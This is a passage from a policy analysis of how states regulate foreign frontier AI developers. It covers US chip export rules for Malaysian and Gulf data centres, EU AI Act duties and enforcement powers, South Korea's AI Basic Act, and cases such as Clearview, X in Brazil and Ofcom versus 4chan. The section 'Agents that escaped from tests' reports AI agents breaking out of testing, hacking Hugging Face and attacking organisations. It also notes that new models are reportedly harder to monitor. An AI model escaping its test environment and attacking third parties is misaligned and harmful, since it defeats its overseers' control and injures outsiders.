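| ByteDance uses the cluster only to recommend TikTok videos | Not on account of the remote access |

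The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies. The exemption could be hard to police, because ByteDance uses AI for both recommendations and chatbots, and Aolani might have trouble telling which one a customer was training on a cluster, especially if the customer had encrypted the data.

BIS may also have trouble applying the rule to rentals that began earlier. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these rentals contestable. An existing operator that fails to get a licence within 90 days will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to withhold new chips than a finding that the old rental was illegal. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

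The rule includes no test of whether a model is safe, but BIS could attach conditions to individual licences, such as requiring Aolani to report large training runs or admit outside inspectors. Because the rule's stated purpose is to protect American security and foreign policy, a condition on protecting the weights from hackers would be easier to defend than one on ordinary product safety.

#### Who checks

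The rule leaves most of the checking to data centre operators and chip exporters, who must investigate their customers, including anyone in China who indirectly owns or controls them. A customer may be hiding behind several holding companies, and operators have little commercial reason to look closely at a tenant who pays on time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sends officers to check whether exported goods are where they should be, but they need the host country's consent to enter a building. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers abroad in 2025. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a BIS rule of October 2024, offered data centres faster access to chips if they became pre-approved "trusted end users", a status that involved on-site reviews.

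Local officials might do more if they had better information. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American restrictions. Two weeks later he asked parliament how Malaysia could enforce them "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that he wants the US government to name the importers.

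Malaysia acted quickly once it knew which companies to act against. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related businesses on its trade blacklist over suspected diversion of advanced chips. According to Mustaffa, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to rent space or provide services to any of the seven. Malaysia, as the host state, thus helped to enforce an American decision on Malaysian territory.

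Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has limited this cooperation. On 1 December he said that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies produce there, but would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him mainly on factories, so it is unclear whether he would also refuse to help stop ByteDance from renting chips.

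The United States can put pressure on Malaysia's government. In the text of the rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

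Banks had already reacted by the time the rule appeared. Three days earlier, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). An operator that cannot borrow money or buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, even if American officials never visit its data centre.

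#### The Gulf campuses

The United States has had more influence over the large Gulf campuses because it negotiated before most of the chips arrived. The Emirati company G42 is building the first one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The US government can therefore act through both the operators and the chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department does not appear to have published the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell who may inspect the chips or which foreign customers may rent them. In return, the UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

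The November 2026 rule also restored older licence requirements that cover the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The exception for American companies applies only to the five newly added countries, so an American operator may need a licence for chips in Abu Dhabi that it would not need in Malaysia. Chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working if relations worsen. The United States could refuse to replace them or stop American companies from servicing them, but either would take time to stop a training run.

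A state could act faster if it could switch the chips off remotely. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and some supporters of such controls also want a way to disable the chips. Nvidia strongly opposes kill switches, arguing that hackers might learn to use them and that foreign buyers would have a good reason to buy from other companies. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

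### Customers who leave, and those who were never there

Each cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to leave American providers. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative. To reassure Europeans, Microsoft had promised that April to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. If it keeps that promise, an American safety order could take effect later at a data centre in Finland.

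The chip rules have a similar drawback. A data-centre company in Johor that stands to lose its Chinese customers may close, or it may install Chinese chips to keep those customers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule partly because it would help "protect America's lead in the AI race". Malaysia has little reason to protect that lead at its own expense. It might be more willing to help with a narrower rule against models that could assist in making a pathogen, since such a pathogen would also endanger Malaysians.

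Defenders of these powers can reply that replacing American suppliers is slow and expensive. Moving one organisation's email is much easier than finding 36,000 advanced chips, and Chinese manufacturers have struggled to match Nvidia in quality or volume. The United States can therefore expect to keep much of its influence over large training runs for some years. Richardson and colleagues think other countries may eventually find substitutes for American chips, in which case American influence through operators would outlast its influence through chips.

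The United States already cannot reach some developers through either the cloud company or the chips. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in countries including India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Most of those projects probably still depend on American chips, but the Chinese company iFlytek says it trains its language models on Huawei's processors. A developer that uses Huawei's processors in a Chinese operator's data centre needs no American licence and has no American cloud account that could be closed.

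## Can states where a model is used demand audits and safety measures?

A developer that trains on Chinese chips in a Chinese operator's data centre may still want European customers, and the EU can set conditions for selling to them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these enforcement powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

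The Commission can demand records, test a model, require new safeguards and order the model's removal from the European market. But nearly all of these powers apply only if the developer offers the model in the Union, and the first serious dispute under the Act is about models that escaped during testing.

### Offering a model in the Union

Article 2 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*) covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Where the model was trained doesn't matter. If ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia and sells access to a German bank, it has the same duties as a French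 company that trained its model in Paris.

EU rules can apply to a model even if its weights never enter Europe. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 also count access through a cloud service or a chatbot as placing a model on the EU market. The EU therefore avoids the import problem that Getty may face in England.

A developer cannot easily avoid the Act's duties by selling through another company. Suppose ByteDance supplies its model only to a Singapore software company, which builds it into a chatbot for Europeans. Under the Commission's guidelines, ByteDance is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the Union. If it has, the Singapore company takes on the provider's duties instead. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

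Article 2 of the EU AI Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union. This rule applies to systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, but not to the models inside them. If an American consultant uses ByteDance's model to write a report and emails the report to Paris, that alone does not bring ByteDance under the Act's rules for models.

### What a foreign developer has to do

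The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on EU copyright law. The dispute over recital 106 arose from the copyright requirement. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate others.

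#### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The second trigger is important because a large cluster crosses the threshold very quickly. An Nvidia B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. If ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the calculation would be:

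36,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or about 3.6 days

In a published answer to questions about its new powers, the European Commission states that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A developer can know this before training crosses the threshold, because it plans a run of this size well in advance and knows how much computing power it has set aside. If the two weeks for notification began only when training crossed the threshold, the Commission might hear nothing for 17 days. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it finds out, perhaps from a whistleblower.

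#### Appointing a representative

Article 54 requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before offering a model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A developer that publishes its model under an open-source licence does not need a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

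ByteDance could appoint one of its European subsidiaries as its representative, while a smaller developer could hire a specialist firm. A hired firm gives the Commission an address and a set of documents, but it has no control over the weights. Article 101 also provides for fines on the developer, not its representative.

#### Managing the risks

Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission expects developers to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

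The security duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure. ByteDance would therefore have to make sure Aolani's data centre in Malaysia was secure enough, presumably by writing requirements into the rental contract. Aolani would have no obligations to the Commission under Article 55, because it is not the provider.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Most leading Western laboratories signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

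### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a model's developer to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information needed to assess its compliance. Unlike a criminal production order, such a request does not depend on suspicion of a crime. The article makes no exception for records stored abroad.

#### Testing the model

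The Commission can also run its own tests under Article 92 if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Testers may get access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers are doing. This would make it harder for a developer to prepare its product for one known test, as Volkswagen did.

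None of these provisions lets EU officials force their way into a building, even inside the Union. A tester in Brussels would log in to the Malaysian cluster through a connection that ByteDance opened. ByteDance could refuse, but it would risk a fine.

Staffing is also a constraint. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but few people are qualified to test frontier models, and many of those have worked for the developers.

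#### Changing or withdrawing it

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards from a developer if a Commission evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

The clause lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and representatives, but oddly omits Article 55, on risk assessment. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects its risk assessment. To request specific safeguards, however, it apparently has to evaluate the model first or get the developer to offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

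A withdrawal applies only to the EU market, so ByteDance could comply by blocking European customers while the servers in Malaysia kept serving everyone else. A request for better safeguards might have more effect abroad, because ByteDance would probably rather maintain one improved model than a safer version for Europe and a riskier one for Asia.

The Commission has also given itself a faster procedure in the implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could challenge this power in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in details rather than create new powers. The Commission would probably reply that a power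 to withdraw a dangerous model is of little use if the procedure takes a year.

#### Fines

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies this maximum whether a developer breaks its safety duties, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing to provide information or access, but this does not appear in the official text. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

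The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must hear the developer's side first. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not expressly authorise them, so the Commission may be unable to charge a developer for each day it refuses to cooperate.

### Models the Act leaves out

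The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work before release. But the Commission expects developers to tell it about a model while they are still training it. Its guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run, and the code of practice calls for lighter tests at set points during development.

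These rules are compatible if the early duties depend on an eventual release. ByteDance has to notify the Commission during training because it plans to offer the model in Europe. If it abandons that plan, it never becomes the provider of that model. But only ByteDance knows its plans. A developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not decided whether to release a model in Europe, and the Commission would have trouble proving otherwise.

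#### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might keep its most capable model for its own staff. Recital 97 of the Act excludes models from the rules if they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion would cover a model that only sorts the company's receipts, but not one that screens job applicants in Berlin.

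Internal AI research is harder to classify. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next commercial model could argue that customers never use the unreleased one. The Commission could answer that the company could not have built the commercial model without it. The word "essential" can support either view, and no court appears to have interpreted it.

#### Trained in Finland, sold in America

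If a company trained a frontier model in Finland and sold it only in the United States, the EU AI Act's model rules would probably not apply, because the company would not have placed the model on the EU market. New York's RAISE Act avoids this gap by also covering models developed in the state.

| Place of training | What the developer does with the model | Do the EU's model rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
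| Malaysia | Sells access to a German bank | Yes |
| Malaysia | Sells only in Asia and clearly excludes use in the Union | No |
| Finland | Sells only in the United States | Probably not |
| Finland | Uses it only for internal work that is not essential to any product and affects nobody's rights | No |
| Anywhere | Uses it internally to provide an essential part of a service for European customers | Yes, on the Commission's reading |

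Finland might not be free to fill the gap with its own AI law. According to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. Finland could argue that its law is still allowed, because the recital is not binding and refers to systems, not models. National security also remains a matter for member states. But a host state inside the EU may have less freedom to regulate training than Malaysia.

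### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents foreign developers in the Union, so he had seen the earlier, more cooperative supervision first-hand.

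The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions to Euractiv, which reported them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some leading developers were not asked because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

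The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It had approached developers that had not published their training-data summaries or had ignored informal enquiries. According to Euractiv, if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the developer risks a fine.

Virkkunen later said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). None of the reports mentions a developer refusing on the ground that it was established or had trained its model outside the EU.

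### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

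According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no proceedings or fines.

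Even if the European Commission opens a case soon, a decision could take a long time. The Commission began proceedings against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

#### Does the Act cover the escapes?

The companies can rely on the plain wording of Article 2, which excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Legal experts raised this objection in October. The exclusion has one exception, for testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face does not fit it well. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody planned the attack.

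Commission officials reportedly look at the effects instead, and argue that the exclusion no longer covers a test once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for example to Hugging Face's users in the EU. This account comes from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. The Commission does not appear to have published the argument.

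The EU could probably make such a rule on the effects ground, but Article 2 contains no exception for tests that go wrong. A judge who accepted the Commission's view would have to infer such an exception from the Act's general aim of preventing harm.

The Commission has a better argument based on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess systemic risks that may come from its development, as well as from its release and use. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the reference to development would mean very little. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar argument in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

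Much may therefore depend on which models escaped and when. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Anthropic had already made Opus 4.7 available in the Union when it ran the test, the exclusion would not apply to that test. The unreleased model is the hardest case for the Commission, because Anthropic may never have become its provider under the Act.

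Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notification makes it slightly harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act has nothing to do with the incident, although a cautious company might notify a regulator without accepting that it had to.

The Commission is probably entitled to ask its questions even if the exclusion protects the tests, because a company's security around unreleased models is good evidence of how well it protects its released ones. A fine for the escapes alone would be much riskier, so the Commission would do better to base any case on weaknesses in how the companies manage the risks of their released models.

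National laws against hacking still apply to a test that the AI Act excludes. But they usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if the engineers believed their agents were isolated from the internet.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is closer to jurisdiction based on effects than the EU's rule on first offering a model in its market. The Korean act excludes AI used solely for national defence or security but has no general exclusion for testing before release. If an escaped agent hacked a hospital in Busan, Korean officials could therefore argue somewhat more easily that their law applied than EU officials could in a similar case.

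The safety duties begin at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the implementing decree adds conditions. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea needs a local representative only if it is large enough, for example if it had at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in revenue the previous year or averaged at least a million Korean users a day. If the representative breaks the act while carrying out its duties, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

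The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would depreciate by that much in roughly twenty minutes, assuming the hardware lasts five years. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

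The same maximum fine applies to failing to appoint a representative and to disobeying an order to stop. A developer with no staff in Korea might decide that paying either fine would be cheaper than a thorough safety assessment.

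## What can a state do when a foreign developer refuses?

South Korea could raise its fines sharply and still collect nothing from a developer with no staff, property or income in the country. To collect, Korean officials would need help from a court where the developer keeps its assets, and courts seldom give foreign regulators that help.

### Why foreign courts will not collect a fine

Courts regularly enforce foreign judgments in private disputes. If a Korean hospital won damages from a Californian software company, it could ask a Californian court to order payment. Most American states have adopted a uniform act for such requests, but it excludes fines, penalties and taxes. English courts make a similar distinction. In 1955 the House of Lords refused to let the Indian government claim unpaid tax from an English company in liquidation. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, a treaty meant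 to make judgments easier to enforce abroad, covers only civil and commercial matters.

The usual justification is that a fine is an act of government, so a Californian judge who collected one for South Korea would be carrying out Korean policy in the United States. Judges would also have to decide which other governments' policies deserved their help, and might have to explain to an offended government why they would collect a fine for poor safety testing but not one for insulting a king.

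The rule against enforcing foreign fines and taxes can protect companies that have done harm, and states sometimes agree to relax it. EU countries collect many of one another's criminal fines, and some tax treaties let one government collect another's taxes. No treaty appears to do this for AI safety fines. Foreign courts are more willing to enforce compensation judgments, so a legislature could partly avoid the problem by letting injured people sue the developer, though this would help only after the model has hurt someone.

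### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European regulators have been trying for years to enforce their privacy laws against Clearview AI, a New York company. Its software collects pictures of faces from public websites, and police forces pay to search them for a match.

| Regulator | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
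| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with its first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if Clearview did not stop |

PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts Clearview's fines at about €100 million in total and reports that the company systematically ignored them. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of them. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, said in 2022 that it had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not cover it, according to Fortune (2024). According to Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch regulator also issued four orders that effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business'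 *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

#### A British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview did fight the British fine. In 2023 a tribunal found that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no power to impose it, because Clearview was serving foreign police forces and government agencies. The Commissioner appealed.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal mostly sided with the Commissioner. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which brings a foreign company under British data protection law. It also found that having foreign governments as customers did not exempt Clearview from that law. The charity Privacy International had argued that only governments themselves can claim such an exemption. If the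 ruling stands, similar reasoning might help a regulator deal with an AI developer that sells its model only to foreign armies or intelligence services.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which has to decide whether the fine was justified. Clearview then got permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*) and does not appear to have ruled yet. More than four years after imposing the fine, the Commissioner is still arguing about whether he had the power to do so, and if he wins, he will still have to collect the money from a company in New York.

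Clearview may care more about the order to delete data than about the fine that came with it. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company argues that having to delete data could end its business. It would have little reason to argue this if it thought it could ignore the order without consequence. A final ruling might deter customers and investors even if no American court enforced it.

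#### Going after the executives

The Austrian privacy group noyb says EU regulators never found a way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Some serious breaches of data protection law are crimes there, and the executives could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

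A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and no charges appear to have followed. The United States would probably not extradite anyone, because its treaties usually require an offence that carries more than a year in prison and the Austrian maximum is one year. But a prosecution could make it risky for Clearview's managers to visit Europe. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. The next month, Telegram said it would give the authorities more data about users suspected of crimes.

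A state can also act against a foreign company's local customers. Sweden's data protection regulator fined the country's own police in 2021 for using Clearview. A government could similarly forbid its banks and hospitals to use an AI model whose developer had refused a safety test. The developer would lose some revenue, and officials would not need to find the company or take it to court.

### What a state can use at home

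A developer with a large local business usually fights a regulator in the local courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged demands from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, for data on how many of their users had seen harmful content. They lost in the High Court on 30 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

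Even then, collecting a fine can take years. Ireland's data protection regulator oversees several American technology companies that have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay, so an unpaid fine in Ireland often means the legal process is unfinished. Clearview, by contrast, may never pay even after it has lost.

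When a developer has few local assets, a state can put pressure on the people and companies it relies on.

| Whom the state can act against | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff or representative | Summon, fine or prosecute them | The developer can close the office |
| Banks and customers that owe the developer money | Freeze accounts and seize payments | A free service may have little money in the country |
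| App stores | Make them remove the app | Websites and installed copies may still work |
| Payment and advertising companies | Make them stop serving the developer | The developer may not need local income |
| Internet providers | Make them block the service | Users can connect through another country |

#### X in Brazil

Brazil used several of these methods against X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered the company to block accounts he considered a threat to democracy. X refused, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. He told X to appoint a new one, and when it did not, he suspended the service throughout Brazil on 30 August. Internet providers blocked it, and anyone who got round the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day.

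Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controlled along with X, and took money from both companies to pay X's fines. In September X moved its traffic to servers run by Cloudflare, which briefly restored the service for many Brazilians. X then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts the court had ordered it to block, and paid the remaining fines. The court let X return on 8 October, 39 days after the suspension.

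Brazil got nearly everything it had asked for, but X had more than 20 million users there, and its sister company Starlink had money in Brazilian banks. A frontier developer with a few thousand Brazilian customers would lose much less by staying away. Seizing Starlink's money was also contentious, because Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders.

#### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy acted against an AI developer that had no office there. On 28 January 2025 its data protection regulator asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

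By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. This stopped most people from installing it, but those who already had it could often keep using it, and the website remained available to many Italians. DeepSeek later cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate investigation in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. The first order made the app harder to get but didn't make DeepSeek accept the regulator's authority. Access to the Italian market may still have given the company a reason to negotiate.

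In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. A safety regulator that relies on app stores may want the power to order them to remove an app, so that it does not have to persuade them that the model is dangerous.

#### Cloudflare in France

A state can extend a block to companies that neither publish nor host the service. In July 2025 the French media regulator, Arcom, told Cloudflare to stop people in France from reaching 19 web addresses linked to Russian media under EU sanctions. Cloudflare runs a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. If the resolver does not return the address, the user's browser cannot find the site.

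Cloudflare objected that it would have to redesign its network, that users could easily switch to another resolver, and that Arcom had not first acted against the publishers or hosts. On 15 July 2026 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, rejected the challenge. According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, the judges reasoned that Cloudflare could choose its own method and already blocked malware and some pornography. Larger providers had also complied without difficulty.

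EU DisinfoLab thinks part of that reasoning is weak. People don't want to land on malware sites, so it matters little if a malware filter is easy to avoid, but some people want to read Russian media. More than one in five French internet users have a VPN, which sends their traffic through another server, often in another country, so they may avoid the block without noticing it.

The ruling is still useful to regulators because the court let a French block take effect through Cloudflare, whose EU representative was in Portugal. Arcom had addressed its order to Cloudflare's subsidiary in Lisbon. An AI regulator would need its own legal basis for such an order, because Arcom relied on EU sanctions and a French internet law.

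Blocking an AI developer's website would also miss many people who use its model. If a Singapore software company builds the model into its own chatbot, the chatbot's French users never connect to the developer's website, so internet providers would have to block the Singapore company as well.

### Ofcom against 4chan

4chan, an American message board with no staff or servers in Britain, has refused nearly everything Ofcom has asked for under the Online Safety Act 2023. In April 2025 Ofcom requested the site's assessment of the risks from illegal content. 4chan did not answer, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that came to £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) sets out further penalties totalling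 £800 a day, which could have added £48,000 by 1 June.

4chan has not paid the earlier fines and has indicated that it does not intend to, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. In August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, asking the court to declare, in effect, that the British act could not be enforced against them (Covington, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025).

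Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. He wrote that the forums were trying to use those courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether the fines violated the First Amendment right to free speech.

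His judgment still gave Ofcom little hope of collecting. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's observations that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties even when they are constitutional. Preston Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and hardly neutral, but the second point is the ordinary rule against collecting another government's fines. That rule would also apply to a fine for skipping an AI safety test, even though such a fine would raise fewer questions about free speech.

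Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the act since March 2025. Four sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged.

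Blocking British users partly achieves Ofcom's aim, since the act exists to protect people in Britain. Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to around 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, most companies answer a regulator even when it would struggle to punish them. A commercial AI developer would probably behave more like those companies than like 4chan, whose users enjoy watching it defy the authorities.

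Ofcom can still ask a British court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan, and objects only to making an American company help.

### When the home state takes the company's side

The American government has increasingly defended its companies against foreign regulators. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. In July the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Justice Moraes, which it lifted in December. Later that month, shortly after the European Commission fined X, the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and to four people who campaign against online hate and disinformation.

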